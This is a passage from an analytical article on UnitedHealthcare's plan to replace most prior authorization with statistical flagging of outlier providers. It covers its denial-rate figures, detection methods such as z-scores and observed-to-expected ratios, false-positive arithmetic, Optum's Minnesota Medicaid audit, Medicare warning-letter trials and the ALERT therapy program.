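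The waiver for rural hospitals might help a little. LeadingAge says it starts on 2 November, but that it is unclear whether a rural hospital could also discharge a patient to a nursing facility without approval. If it could, LeadingAge worries that the facility would have to prove medical necessity when it submitted the claim. On 1 December, UnitedHealthcare began requiring prior authorization for some vascular embolizations, which slightly increases the number of services that need approval.

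Some doctors doubt that they will have less work even for the codes on the lists. Vikas Patel, an orthopedic surgeon at the University of Colorado, told Becker's Physician Leadership that the insurer's criteria for a procedure, such as failed physical therapy and failed medication, will still apply when the claim arrives. If he is right, surgeons will have to gather the same documents but will no longer find out in advance whether they are good enough.

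### The 2 percent

UnitedHealthcare says that 2% of medical services need prior authorization, and in its federal filing for Medicaid, UnitedHealthcare (2026) describes the figure as the share of claims that require it. The figure cannot be a share of the kinds of care the company covers, because the 812 codes on the commercial list would then be 2% of about 40,000 codes, far more than exist. Most claims are for things like office visits and blood tests, so a low percentage is compatible with a long list of codes. It is also compatible with seriously ill patients needing approval quite often, because one operation may come with dozens of claims that don't require it.

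Only 2% of claims needed approval before the cut. The share that the cut frees from review depends on how many of those claims were for the codes that the company dropped. If the dropped codes made up 30% of them, the cut would affect 0.6% of all claims. If they made up 5%, as in the first row of the example above, it would affect 0.1%, and if they made up half, it would affect 1%.

### "Around 92%" and "less than 24 hours"

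In the May release, the company says around 92% of requests are approved "and in less than 24 hours, on average". Because the 24 hours is an average, some approvals may take much longer, and the share of requests approved within a day could be well below 92%. In the Medicaid filing, the company says it approves nearly half of requests in real time. If half of all requests took no time, the rest could take almost two days each and the average would still be under 24 hours.

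Decision times also vary widely between programs, which the average doesn't show. For 45,798 ordinary requests in Arizona's long-term care program in 2025, the median time to a decision was one day but the mean was almost 30 days, so some requests must have taken months. (The filing labels these figures the other way round, apparently by mistake, since the mean could not be one day if half the requests took 29.7 days or more.) In most of the other state programs, the mean was under three days.

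### Why KFF found a denial rate of 17%

The company's approval rate implies that it denies about 8% of requests, but KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts its denial rate for ordinary Medicare Advantage requests at 17%. The average among the six large insurers in that analysis was 12%, and Elevance had the lowest rate, at 5%.

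The inclusion of every kind of plan in the 92% does not explain the gap, because UnitedHealthcare's approval rate for Medicare Advantage alone is higher than 92%. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (April 2026) gives the rates UnitedHealthcare published for separate markets, and comparing them with KFF's August analysis shows where the figures disagree.

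| Kind of plan | Denial rate implied by UnitedHealthcare's approval rate | Denial rate for ordinary requests in KFF's August analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | about 20% | 21% |
| Medicaid | about 8% | 11% |
| Medicare Advantage | about 5% | 17% |

The two sets of figures almost agree for exchange plans and are fairly close for Medicaid. They differ widely only for Medicare Advantage, so a general difference in method is unlikely to fully explain the gap.

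Part of the gap comes from how KFF calculated its average. UnitedHealthcare reports its Medicare Advantage figures separately for each of its contracts with the government, and KFF weighted the contracts by their number of members. Rigney added up the requests instead and found that the company had initially denied 12.9% of 8.6 million. For example, two contracts might have 100,000 members each, but one receives 300,000 requests and denies 2%, while the other receives 100,000 and denies 20%. Weighting by members gives an average of 11%, but only 6.5% of all requests are denied. UnitedHealthcare's actual denial rates differ by about as much, at 1.9% and 23% on two of its largest contracts, which had nearly two million requests each.

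Rigney also included urgent requests, which KFF reported separately and which UnitedHealth denied less often. These two choices probably account for most of the difference between 17% and 12.9%.

That is still far from the company's own figure, which Rigney gives more exactly as 95.4% approved, or 4.6% denied. Rigney thinks the gap mostly comes from definitions, because the company counts requests that succeed on appeal as approved and combines different lines of business. The first reason is valid but explains very little of the gap. Patients and doctors appealed only about a tenth of the denials, and the 63,314 that UnitedHealthcare reversed were 0.74% of all requests. Counting those as approvals lowers the denial rate from 12.9% to about 12.2%. Combining lines of business could explain the 92%, but it is hard to see how it applies to the 95.4%, which the company presents as its rate for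 Medicare Advantage alone.

More than seven percentage points therefore remain unexplained. The company's Medicaid filing may help explain them. In it, the company attributes variation between its overall and contract-level figures partly to "different data sets". It also says the federal numbers include requests it refused because documents were missing or the plan did not cover the service, and requests whose decisions it delegated to medical groups, dental companies and others. If UnitedHealthcare leaves some of these out of its advertised rate for Medicare Advantage, that rate would look much better than the one in the filing. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the exchange figures are hardly affected.

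The best figure for how often UnitedHealthcare initially refused Medicare Advantage requests in 2025 is 12.9%, because it counts each request once. KFF's 17% is closer to the rate in the average member's contract. The 4.6% figure is hard to use until the company explains what it includes.

An insurer can have a high denial rate without refusing more care. KFF points out that an insurer that reviews only doubtful cases will deny a larger share of them than one that reviews everything. In earlier work, it found that Medicare Advantage insurers with fewer requests per member tended to deny a larger share, so insurers had about the same number of denials per member. If UnitedHealthcare has the fewest requirements in Medicare Advantage, as it says, that could explain some of its high rate.

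The October cut should raise the company's denial rate for the same reason. Suppose it receives 100 requests and denies 8. If it then stops reviewing 30 requests that it would have approved, it denies 8 out of 70, or 11%. Its approval rate falls from 92% to 89%, even though it denies no more requests than before. The reports for 2026 will include only three months under the new lists, so the effect should be clearer in the figures for 2027.

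## What makes a billing pattern unusual

Noel's alternative to prior authorization depends on software to identify outlier providers. UnitedHealthcare has not explained how its software does this, but researchers and other insurers have published their methods, most of which follow similar steps.

The software first turns each provider's claims into numbers that describe how the provider practices, such as tests per patient, the share of office visits billed at the highest-paying level, and how often the provider repeats a test within a year. It then compares these numbers with those of a peer group, such as all cardiologists in the state, and adjusts for how sick each provider's patients are, because sicker patients need more care. It scores how far each provider is from the peer group and flags those whose scores pass a threshold.

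One common score is the standardized score, or z-score. It measures the distance from the peer average in standard deviations, which reflect how much the peers differ among themselves:

z = (provider's value − peer average) ÷ peer standard deviation

Another is the observed-to-expected ratio:

O/E = services the provider billed ÷ services expected for the same patients

To find the expected number, the insurer groups patients by characteristics such as diagnosis and age. It calculates how often the peers provide the service to each group, then applies those rates to the provider's own patients. A ratio of 2 means the provider billed the service twice as often as its peers would have for similar patients.

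The threshold largely determines how many providers the software flags. If a feature follows a bell curve, about 13 of every 10,000 providers will have a z-score above 3 even if nobody has done anything wrong. If the insurer checks 20 unrelated features, about 270 will exceed the threshold on at least one. Real billing data usually has more extreme values than a bell curve, so the actual numbers would be higher. An insurer can also flag a fixed share of providers, such as the top 5%, but that produces 500 flags per 10,000 providers even if they all bill honestly.

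### A cardiologist who runs a heart-failure clinic

Suppose an insurer looks at the share of each cardiologist's patients who have an echocardiogram during the year. The average for all cardiologists in the state is 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the insurer flags anyone with a z-score of 3 or more.

One cardiologist runs a heart-failure clinic where 248 of 400 patients (62%) had a scan. With an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the z-score is (62 − 30) ÷ 10 = 3.2, so the software flags the clinic. If the insurer instead compares the same billing only with that of other heart-failure clinics, where the average is 58% and the standard deviation is 8 points, the z-score is 0.5 and the software doesn't flag the clinic.

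Adjusting for the patients' illnesses has a similar effect. Suppose cardiologists scan 70% of patients with heart failure each year and 20% of their other patients. An ordinary practice of 400 patients, 80 of whom have heart failure, would be expected to do 56 + 64 = 120 scans. The clinic also has 400 patients, but 320 have heart failure, so its expected number is 224 + 16 = 240. It did 248 scans, which gives an observed-to-expected ratio of 248 ÷ 240, or 1.03.

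Now take a second cardiologist, who has an ordinary mix of patients but scans half of them.

| | Heart-failure clinic | Ordinary practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scanned | 248 of 400 (62%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| z-score among all cardiologists | 3.2 (flagged) | 2.0 (not flagged) |
| Expected scans | 240 | 120 |
| O/E ratio | 1.03 | 1.67 |

The simple comparison flags the clinic, even though it scans about as many patients as expected, and misses the practice, which scans two-thirds more than expected.

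A weakness of this adjustment is that the diagnoses come from the provider's own claims. If the second cardiologist recorded heart failure for another 160 patients, the expected number of scans would rise from 120 to 200 and the ratio would fall to 1. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection* (Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu, 2022), a study of Medicare hospitals, reduces this problem by estimating each patient's health from the previous five years of claims. It ignores the diagnoses that the hospital recorded during the stay under examination.

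A narrow peer group can also hide a problem. If every heart-failure clinic in the state orders too many scans, none will stand out. Comparing providers with their peers also won't detect an increase in billing across a whole profession. Noel said in June 2026 that providers' AI billing tools had raised the intensity of services and the cost per encounter, according to Becker's *UnitedHealthcare CEO*. If most providers adopt such tools, the peer average will rise too.

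### Why small practices look extreme

A cardiologist with only 10 patients in the plan can look extreme by chance. If each patient has a 30% chance of needing a scan, the chance that at least six of the 10 need one is about 5%. Six out of 10 is 60%, a z-score of 3, so the software would flag about one in 20 ordinary practices of this size. For a practice with 400 patients and the same 30% chance, the probability of reaching 60% is practically zero.

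Statisticians deal with this by shrinking each provider's rate toward the peer average, and they shrink it more when there are fewer patients:

adjusted rate = w × provider's own rate + (1 − w) × peer average, where w = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of patients, and k is the variance due to chance for a single patient divided by the variance of the real differences between providers. In this example, k is about 0.20 ÷ 0.01 = 20. With 10 patients, w is one-third, so a rate of 60% shrinks to 40% and the z-score falls from 3 to 1. With 400 patients, w is 0.95, so the heart-failure clinic's 62% shrinks only to about 60.5%. The insurer still flags the clinic when comparing it with all cardiologists, because shrinking doesn't correct a poorly chosen peer group. Shrinking can also let a small practice that orders too many scans go unnoticed for years.

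Some systems leave out providers with too little data. Park and Brociner (2026), in *Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Review*, describe one built by their company, Falcon Health. Its national ranking includes only providers with at least four quarters of history and $10,000 in the current quarter. The system compares providers within their specialty if at least 30 of them qualify, and otherwise puts them into a larger pool.

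Small peer groups cause a different problem. One doctor with extreme billing raises both the group's average and its standard deviation, which limits that doctor's own z-score. In a group of n doctors, the highest possible z-score is (n − 1) ÷ √n. For five doctors this is about 1.8, and a threshold of 3 can never flag anyone in a group of 10 or fewer.

Thomo, Koja and Elezi (2026) studied groups this small in *A Multi-Indicator Concentration Index for Primary-Care Reimbursement Analytics*. Half of the 30 Albanian health centers in their data had fewer than five doctors. They divided each doctor's figures by the center's median, which one doctor's extreme figures hardly change. This does not help with a doctor who works alone, because that doctor's ratio to the median is always 1.

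### How many of 10,000 providers would be flagged wrongly

Two numbers describe how well a detection system works. Sensitivity is the share of providers with a real billing problem that the system flags, and specificity is the share of providers without one that it does not flag. UnitedHealthcare has published neither, so the figures below are illustrative.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 providers, or 2%, have a real billing problem. With a sensitivity of 80%, the system flags 160 of them and misses 40. With a specificity of 95%, it correctly clears 9,310 of the other 9,800 and wrongly flags 490. About three-quarters of the 650 flagged providers therefore have no billing problem. The company could still truthfully advertise the system as about 95% accurate, because it classifies 9,470 of the 10,000 providers correctly.

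| Providers with a real problem | Specificity | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 160 | 490 | 75% |
| 2% | 99% | 160 | 98 | 38% |
| 10% | 95% | 800 | 450 | 36% |

Sensitivity is 80% in every row. When real problems are rare, a small drop in specificity produces many wrong flags, because the higher false-positive rate applies to nearly all the providers.

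Whether 490 wrong flags are acceptable depends on what the insurer does with them. A phone call takes a practice a few minutes, while a hold on its payments could threaten its survival.

### Telling fraud from error, overuse and specialization

A provider can be an outlier because of fraud, such as billing for visits that never took place, or unintentional error, such as entering a wrong code. Other causes are overuse, which is real care that the patient did not need, and specialization, which is an unusual but legitimate practice like the heart-failure clinic's. *Explainable unsupervised anomaly detection for healthcare insurance data* (De Meulemeester, De Smet and colleagues, 2025) states that it can be difficult to distinguish these causes using billing data alone.

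Contradictions are easy to find in claims. If a provider bills for more than 24 hours of timed services in a day, or bills twice for one scan, the bills are probably wrong. Fang and Gong, whose work Park and Brociner cite, converted Medicare procedure codes into working hours and identified about 2,300 physicians billing more than 100 hours a week. Such results depend on how many minutes the researchers assign to each code, and they don't show whether a physician lied, made mistakes or billed for work that colleagues did.

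A close look at claims can often reveal specialization too. De Meulemeester and colleagues worked with Belgium's largest health insurance fund, and their software flagged a general practitioner with unusually high bills. The procedure codes showed that this doctor mostly helped with orthopedic surgery in hospitals, including knee and hip replacements. The software then found several similar doctors, a trend the fund's experts hadn't known about. The researchers note that this behavior does not in itself indicate fraud or waste. These doctors' bills looked unusual because they were compared with those of general practitioners, most of whom do a different job.

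Overuse is much harder to detect because claims usually leave out the symptoms and earlier results that determine whether a patient needed a scan. In *Assessment of inpatient multimodal cardiac imaging appropriateness at large academic medical centers*, researchers compared the reasons for 365 echocardiograms at three hospitals with professional criteria from 2011 and rated 7% of the scans as rarely appropriate. The rate was 8% for general internists and 6% for cardiologists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If unnecessary scans are spread as evenly among individual doctors as they were between these two groups, comparing doctors will find few outliers, even though the insurer is paying for many of these scans.

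Claims alone are rarely enough to distinguish fraud from error, because the difference is intent. Park and Brociner call it speculation to treat a statistical pattern as evidence of intent. Two practices might bill the same wrong code equally often, one because a manager ordered it and the other because someone misread the manual.

Some fraud also doesn't show up as an outlier. *A Taxonomic Framework Based on Machine Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* warns that insurers are unlikely to catch careful fraudsters if they rely only on this kind of model. A provider who adds one false visit a week may stay close to the peer average indefinitely.

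### What machine learning adds to simple rules

The simplest detection systems use fixed rules, such as flagging any provider who bills for more than 24 hours in a day. Rules are easy to explain and contest, but each one detects only the pattern it was written to detect.

Machine learning can find patterns that nobody wrote a rule for. Supervised learning uses providers whom investigators have labeled good or bad to find others that resemble the bad ones. But reliable labels are hard to get. Park and Brociner looked at 83 providers whose Medicare billing rights the government had revoked. Only two had lost them for billing abuse or false information, compared with 27 for failing to meet standards or enrollment rules. A model trained on this list would mostly learn to recognize providers with compliance problems.

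Unsupervised learning doesn't need labels, which are scarce. The software looks for providers who are unlike the rest, including those with an odd combination of features, none of which is extreme alone. However, it has no information about which kinds of unusual billing are bad.

In an early study with a measured result, Shekhar and colleagues analyzed 11.2 million Medicare hospital claims from 2017, covering 7,661 providers. They estimated how much more each hospital cost than its patients' medical histories and locations could explain, looked for rare patterns in the diagnosis and procedure codes, and compared each hospital's mix of billing categories with that of similar hospitals. Each analysis produced a ranking, and the researchers combined the three using instant-runoff voting, a method used in some elections.

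To test the ranking, Shekhar and colleagues searched Justice Department press releases about Medicare for hospital names. About one hospital in 20 appeared in them, but 21 of the 50 ranked most suspicious did, about eight times the rate expected by chance. This is impressive for software that had no examples of fraud to learn from. The researchers argue that some of the other 29 may have committed fraud without being caught, since the department cannot pursue every case. Others may just be unusual. The researchers identified teaching hospitals separately because research there could make their claims look abnormal.

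The Belgian study compared 15 unsupervised methods on 11,851 general practitioners. The insurer had already identified 38 of them as outliers because they used certain billing codes excessively. Each method's score was the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen known outlier above a randomly chosen other doctor. Random ranking would score 0.5, and the best methods scored 0.82. With those methods, an average of about 2,100 other doctors ranked above each known outlier. Some of those doctors may have been undiscovered outliers, but the insurer could hardly have investigated all of them.

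In this study, data preparation mattered more than the choice of advanced method. One neural network scored 0.51 when every billing code was a separate yes-or-no column, and 0.82 when the codes were first compressed so that related ones had similar values. That was only slightly better than a much simpler method, which scored 0.81 on the same compressed data. The simpler method checks how extreme a doctor is on each feature separately and combines the results, which is similar to adding up z-scores.

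Park and Brociner came to a similar conclusion after studying 1.27 million American providers. They first tried to predict each provider's billing and flag those whose actual billing was far from the prediction. The previous quarter's figures contained most of the useful information, and more complex models improved the predictions only slightly or unreliably. They settled on a simpler description of how much each provider bills, for what, and how both have changed.

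Of the 1,000 providers they reviewed, the 250 highest-ranked in each of four quarters, only six later lost their Medicare billing rights. That rate of 0.6% is 218 times what random selection would achieve, because such losses are so rare (about one in 36,000). Five of the six involved site inspections or reporting, and just one involved abusive billing. Even the top 1,000 in each quarter included none of the providers on the government's separate list of those excluded from federal health programs. As with the hospitals, some highly ranked providers may have had problems that nobody discovered.

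The ranking was also unstable. The overlap that Park and Brociner report implies that only about 350 to 370 of the top 1,000 providers were still there a quarter later. They designed the ranking to react to recent changes, so some turnover is intended. It could still be a problem for an insurer that wants to talk to outliers one-on-one, because many may no longer be outliers by the time it contacts them.

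Thomo and colleagues scored each of 335 Albanian doctors from 0 to 100 on nine measures, using an index without machine learning. The weights are published, so a doctor can see exactly where the points came from. On each measure based on the center's median, a doctor gets no points at or below the median and full points above three times the median. The index picked out a different group of doctors from the three machine-learning methods they compared it with. It tended to pick out doctors whose spending was only moderately high but who had unusually many new cases and changes of treatment.

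Thomo and colleagues then asked two reviewers to rate 60 of the cases without seeing the scores. The index scored 0.88 against their ratings, on the same scale as the Belgian study, with a wide margin of error (0.62 to 0.97). The reviewers were coauthors and saw the same indicators that the index uses, so the test shows that the index can reproduce an expert's reading of the same figures. It doesn't show that the high-scoring doctors prescribed badly, and the researchers say that a high score is not a probability of misconduct.

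Simple statistical methods appeal to insurers because they are cheap. *Enhancing Healthcare Integrity Using Simple Statistical Methods* (Plesničar, Bagari Bizjak and Jazbinšek, 2025) applied standard outlier tests to the bills of 30 dermatology providers in Slovenia. The study used ten-year-old data to avoid harming the reputation of current providers.

A literature review, *Economic impact of health insurance fraud, waste, and abuse*, found that machine learning consistently outperformed many conventional statistical techniques on historical claims. It also reported that most of the studies were retrospective and might not reflect performance in routine use. Machine learning probably helps an insurer decide which files to open first. None of these studies measures how often a system in use at an American insurer wrongly flags providers, which is the number that matters most for UnitedHealthcare's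 plan.

### What is public about UnitedHealth's systems

The most detailed public information comes from Minnesota's Medicaid program. In October 2025, Optum, UnitedHealthcare's sister company, began checking the program's claims for 14 services that the state considered at high risk of fraud. The one-year contract is worth $2.3 million, according to Minnesota Reformer (2026).

Optum's *Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) lists 183 tests, which it calls analytics. Of these, 116 check whether claims break the state's billing rules, for example by charging twice for one service. The other 67 look for excessive behavior, such as billing the same procedure for a very large number of patients. Optum uses the label "Impossible Days" for timed services that add up to more than 24 hours in a day, and "Questionable Travel" for trips longer than two and a half hours. Optum's *Phase 1 Summary Report* (2026),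 dated one day earlier, gives the total as 192 without explaining the difference.

Optum calls the process "AI-enabled", but the published sections describe a fairly modest role for AI. A tool called the "AI Policy to SQL Engine" helped turn the state's written policies into database queries, which analysts reviewed and corrected. Each query applies a fixed rule. The published sections don't describe any model that learns from claims what normal billing looks like, though the redacted parts might.

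Optum also ranks the providers it flags. It gives high priority to an "egregious pattern and/or significant financial impact", medium to a clear pattern with moderate amounts, and low to a pattern involving little money. The definitions contain no numbers, so a provider could not use them to work out its own ranking. By mid-January Optum had referred 19 providers to the state, with a combined $21.4 million in claims.

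The results show that the amount flagged depends heavily on the rule used. Optum identified $52.3 million in claims that clearly broke the state's rules, out of $9.4 billion in past claims. It listed another $1.7 billion as potential savings if the state clarified its policies. A later addendum puts potentially improper payments at about $1.0 billion, according to Open Minds' *Minnesota Medicaid Audit Flags $1 Billion In Potentially Improper Payments*. Optum says none of these amounts is a finding of fraud.

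More than $1 billion of the $1.7 billion came from autism centers, where Optum flagged over 90% of claims. A test that flags nine claims in ten cannot pick out unusual providers, so either the policy is too vague or the test is wrong. John Connolly, a deputy commissioner at the state's Department of Human Services, told Minnesota Reformer that the system might be flagging claims that deserved approval, or the centers might not know how to file correctly.

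The state and Optum were processing about 100,000 new claims every two weeks. In the first cycle, the state denied just over 70 and found no sign of fraud. According to Connolly (2026), in *House Human Services Committee Hearing*, state staff review each flagged claim individually and use what they learn to refine the tests. The state should therefore be able to calculate how often Optum's flags are wrong, but neither its presentation nor Optum's reports include that figure.

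Optum Rx, the company's pharmacy benefit business, uses a tool that looks more like what Noel described. Fierce Healthcare's *A look at how Optum Rx is using AI* reports that the tool flags irregularities in real time for human auditors, who contact the pharmacist. The tool once found that a patient was at risk of taking a double dose, and the pharmacist corrected the prescription. Another time, a pharmacist had ordered more than 30 cases of a drug that nobody needed and canceled the order after the auditor called. Optum Rx says a human makes every final decision.

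The company reports a 35% reduction in audits that find nothing, and an average recovery of $2 million for clients who buy its advanced pharmacy services. The reduction is good news for pharmacies, but it's hard to interpret without knowing how many audits found nothing before. If 60 of every 100 audits found nothing before, 39 would now, and auditors would still be auditing many honest pharmacists. The reduction could also come partly from doing fewer audits, and it doesn't measure how many problems the tool misses.

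Optum has also used the word "outlier" for patients. ProPublica's *UnitedHealth's Playbook for Limiting Mental Health Coverage* reports that the company flagged people who had more than 30 therapy sessions in eight months. It expected this "outlier management" to contribute to savings of up to $52 million. Eight months is about 35 weeks, so the cutoff would catch nearly anyone who saw a therapist every week. The cutoff is fixed, with no peer group or adjustment for how ill the patient is. ProPublica also reports that three states had found an earlier United algorithm program illegal by the end of 2021.

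UnitedHealthcare's *From bytes to insights*, a December 2025 article for employers, credits advanced analytics with catching fraud and billing mistakes "with greater accuracy than traditional methods" and with saving employers billions of dollars a year. It gives no accuracy figures and does not name the methods it compares.

### What UnitedHealthcare has not disclosed

No public information connects the Minnesota or pharmacy systems to the one Noel described in May. UnitedHealthcare has not disclosed which features that system uses, its thresholds or error rates, how it chooses peer groups, or whether it adjusts for sicker patients. Quartz's account of the interview doesn't mention any of these, and it is unclear whether the flags come from machine learning, fixed rules or both. A cardiologist with a heart-failure clinic therefore can't tell whether the company would compare the clinic with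 similar ones or with every cardiologist in the state.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping some of this secret, because fraudsters who knew the thresholds could bill just below them. Connolly gave a similar reason for some of the redactions in Minnesota, and Optum (2026) marks its assessment of the state's claims-checking software as a trade secret. The argument is much weaker for keeping peer groups secret, since doctors can't easily change their specialty to avoid a flag, and it hardly applies to error rates. UnitedHealthcare could publish how many of the providers it contacts turn out to have a good explanation without revealing its thresholds.

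## What happens to a provider who is flagged

Noel said UnitedHealthcare would raise its concerns with outlier providers one-on-one. The published accounts of his interview don't cover what the company does if a provider disagrees or doesn't call back. An insurer can do anything from sending a letter, which a doctor can ignore, to ending the doctor's contract.

### What an insurer can do

A network provider's rights depend partly on its contract with UnitedHealthcare, and these contracts are private. Public rules set minimum standards for only some of the actions UnitedHealthcare can take against a provider.

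The mildest action is a letter comparing a provider's figures with those of similar providers. Medicare has sent physicians such letters, called comparative billing reports, since at least 2010, according to *Medicare Letters To Curb Overprescribing Of Controlled Substances Had No Detectable Effect* (Sacarny, Yokum and colleagues, 2016). The doctor doesn't have to answer, and there is no decision to appeal. The letter can still act as a warning, because fraud investigators often choose their targets through similar comparisons. The letter affects patients only if the doctor changes their treatment.

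A phone call is harder to ignore, and the caller can ask about individual patients. A call may be the quickest way for a cardiologist with a good explanation, such as a clinic full of heart-failure patients, to clear up a wrong flag. But it may also be the start of a formal review, and the cardiologist can't always tell whether it is.

If the insurer demands medical records, the practice has to find, copy and send them. Network contracts usually require providers to cooperate, and a provider who misses the deadline may lose the payment even if the care was necessary.

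Prepayment review also delays payment. If a practice bills an insurer $60,000 a month and the review holds each claim for an extra 45 days, the practice is short $90,000 for as long as the review lasts, even if the insurer eventually pays every claim. Payment deadlines limit such delays, and Optum's *California Network Manual* (2025) shortens the deadline for mental health claims from 45 to 30 days starting in January 2026. But such deadlines often apply only to claims that need no further information, and a claim under review usually needs more.

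By mid-January 2026, Optum had flagged more than $2.9 million in Minnesota Medicaid claims before payment. It reported them to the state, which decides what to do with them. In UnitedHealthcare's own plans, the same company finds the outlier and decides whether to pay.

An insurer can also pay less than the provider billed, for example by treating a long office visit as a shorter one. The provider learns of this from the payment notice and has to dispute each claim. Many practices will not dispute a $30 difference. The patient may even pay slightly less.

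Recoupment can involve much larger sums because it covers past claims. An auditor might examine 50 claims, find that the records do not support 10 of them, and apply the 20% error rate to everything the practice billed for that service. If the practice billed $400,000, the insurer would ask for $80,000 back. The contract and state law determine whether the insurer may extrapolate like this. California gives the health plans it regulates 365 days to request money back unless there was fraud or misrepresentation. As with other refusals to pay after care, the network provider usually bears the loss and has to dispute it under the contract.

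An insurer could also bring back prior authorization for one provider while exempting everyone else. UnitedHealthcare has not announced such a rule, but it would fit Noel's idea of replacing blanket requirements with attention to individuals. It would burden patients more than the other financial measures would, because the provider's patients would wait for approvals that another doctor's patients don't need. They would probably not know this when they chose the doctor.

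Removal from the network is the most severe action. Patients must change doctors or pay out-of-network prices, and a practice that gets a third of its income from UnitedHealthcare might not survive. Under section 422.202 of the federal regulations, a Medicare Advantage plan that suspends or terminates a physician's contract must give its reasons in writing, including any profiling data it used to evaluate the physician. The physician can then ask for a hearing before a panel of mostly peers. If the plan only holds a doctor's claims for review, that section gives the doctor no equivalent right to see the comparison that led to the flag.

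### Two trials of warning letters

Medicare's randomized trials provide good evidence on whether letters alone change what doctors do. In the trial Sacarny and colleagues reported in 2016, the letters were about Schedule II controlled drugs, the legal drugs with the highest risk of abuse, such as oxycodone and amphetamines.

CMS looked for people who prescribed far more of these drugs than others in the same state and specialty in at least two of the years from 2011 to 2013. It found 1,525, who wrote on average about five times as many of these prescriptions as their peers. They made up 0.2% of the drugs' prescribers in Medicare but wrote about 10% of the prescriptions. CMS didn't adjust for how sick their patients were, reasoning that such extreme volumes were probably inappropriate anyway. In partial support, Sacarny and colleagues note that investigators had already examined 21% of the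 group for fraud or abuse.

The researchers randomly assigned half of the prescribers to receive a letter in September 2014 and the other half to receive nothing. After excluding seven who had died, they had 760 prescribers in the letter group and 758 in the control group. The letter used text and graphs to show how much the prescriber differed from the peer group, but it did not threaten a penalty.

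Over the next 90 days, prescribers in the control group averaged 461 prescriptions. Those in the letter group averaged 3.5 more (0.8%) after adjustment for earlier prescribing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 6.4 fewer prescriptions to 13.4 more, so the letters are unlikely to have reduced prescribing by more than 1.4%. The researchers also found no effect over 180 days, or among prescribers whom investigators had not yet examined.

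Delivery problems cannot explain much of why the reduction was so small. The post office returned 131 letters, about 17%, and CMS sent those again to corrected addresses. Even if only half of the prescribers read the letter, a 1.4% reduction across the whole group would mean a reduction of less than 3% among those who read it.

Sacarny and colleagues revised their approach for the next campaign, which concerned quetiapine (Seroquel), an antipsychotic. Doctors often give it to people with dementia, although antipsychotics may increase their risk of falls and death. CMS used more recent data and better addresses, and wrote to each prescriber several times to make it clear that Medicare was monitoring them. A study of household energy use had found that repeated letters had longer-lasting effects, and research on tax collection had found that warnings about penalties worked better than appeals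 to fairness.

This trial, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2018, covered 5,055 primary care physicians who prescribed unusually large amounts of quetiapine. Half received three letters telling them that their prescribing was high and that Medicare was reviewing it. The others received a placebo letter on an unrelated subject.

| | Controlled drugs (2016) | Quetiapine (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 1,518 | 5,055 |
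| Letters to each | one | three |
| Told that they were under review | no | yes |
| Control group received | nothing | an unrelated letter |
| Change in prescribing | none detected (+0.8%) over 90 days | −11.1% over nine months, −15.6% over two years |

The trials do not show why their results differed so much. The second trial used firmer and more frequent letters, but it also involved a different drug and different doctors. A doctor may find it easier to stop quetiapine for a patient who sleeps badly than to reduce oxycodone for someone dependent on it. Some of the controlled-drug prescribers may also have been committing fraud, in which case they already knew their prescribing was unusual.

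Another trial from 2018 suggests that letters about controlled drugs can work if they are personal enough. In *Opioid Prescribing Decreases After Learning of a Patient's Fatal Overdose*, Jason Doctor and colleagues studied 861 clinicians in San Diego County who had prescribed to someone who later died of an overdose. The county medical examiner wrote to some of them about the death, and their opioid prescribing fell by about 10% over the next three months compared with the others. A health insurer reviewing bills for echocardiograms or hernia repairs will rarely be able to send such a personal message.

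The evidence on harm is fairly reassuring. In the quetiapine trial, deaths and hospital use were similar in both groups over nine months. A later analysis of patients with dementia found a lasting reduction in prescribing and no sign of worse health, according to the Columbia Mailman School of Public Health. But the letters reduced quetiapine use both among patients with no well-supported reason to take it (by about 6%) and among those whose diagnosis justified it (by about 2%). Doctors warned about their totals have to decide for themselves which patients' prescriptions to change, and some will cut back on useful treatment.

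That matters less for quetiapine, a risky drug with alternatives, than for a test that finds heart disease. The trials therefore give stronger support for contacting outliers about care that is often harmful than about care that is usually beneficial.

### ALERT

UnitedHealth has already run a program that closely resembles the one Noel described, called ALERT (Algorithms for Effective Reporting and Treatment), which covered psychotherapy. UnitedHealthcare calls it an "outlier management program" in its *NYAG and United Behavioral Health Outpatient Services Settlement Information*. Software searched claims for unusual patterns, and staff then called the therapist.

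Ed Jones helped develop ALERT to find patients at risk of suicide or substance abuse while he was at PacifiCare Behavioral Health, which later merged with United. United then used it to look for too much therapy. Jones told ProPublica (2024) that using it to limit care was "perverting a process that was really pretty good".

At one point the system had more than 50 algorithms and flagged up to 15% of patients in outpatient care. The triggers included:

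- more than 20 sessions in six months
- sessions twice a week for six weeks
- a therapist who worked more than eight hours a day
- a therapist who used the same diagnosis for most clients
- sessions on weekends or holidays

Several of these describe ordinary practice, such as weekly therapy that lasts more than five months. A therapist who specializes in trauma will record the same diagnosis for many clients, and one who treats people in crisis may well work on Sundays. The thresholds were fixed, like Optum's later cutoff of 30 sessions in eight months.

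After a flag, a licensed clinician known as a "care advocate" called the therapist and worked through a script. If the advocate thought the treatment did not meet the company's criteria and the therapist would not change it, the case went to another clinician for peer review. That reviewer could end coverage.

In court filings reported by ProPublica, the regulators alleged that United paid advocates bonuses based on productivity and expected them to get the treatment changed or refer the therapist to peer review in 20% of cases. Advocates were allegedly referring 40% at one point. A peer review usually lasted less than 12 minutes, and the therapist had to give a "clear and compelling" reason to continue treatment. The 20% target is hard to reconcile with an open conversation, because the advocate has to find fault with a certain number of therapists.

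Seven former advocates, who asked not to be named, told ProPublica that they rarely came across care that was inappropriate or violated clinical standards. They mostly questioned therapy because it had exceeded a certain number of sessions. Their accounts are anecdotal, but we would expect them if the thresholds caught so many ordinary patients.

New York and the U.S. Department of Labor calculated that United had refused to pay for over 34,000 therapy sessions, worth $8 million, in the state between 2013 and 2020. According to the regulators, the company estimated that it saved about $330 per member each time it used the program. Some patients who lost their therapy ended up in the hospital.

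### Why regulators objected

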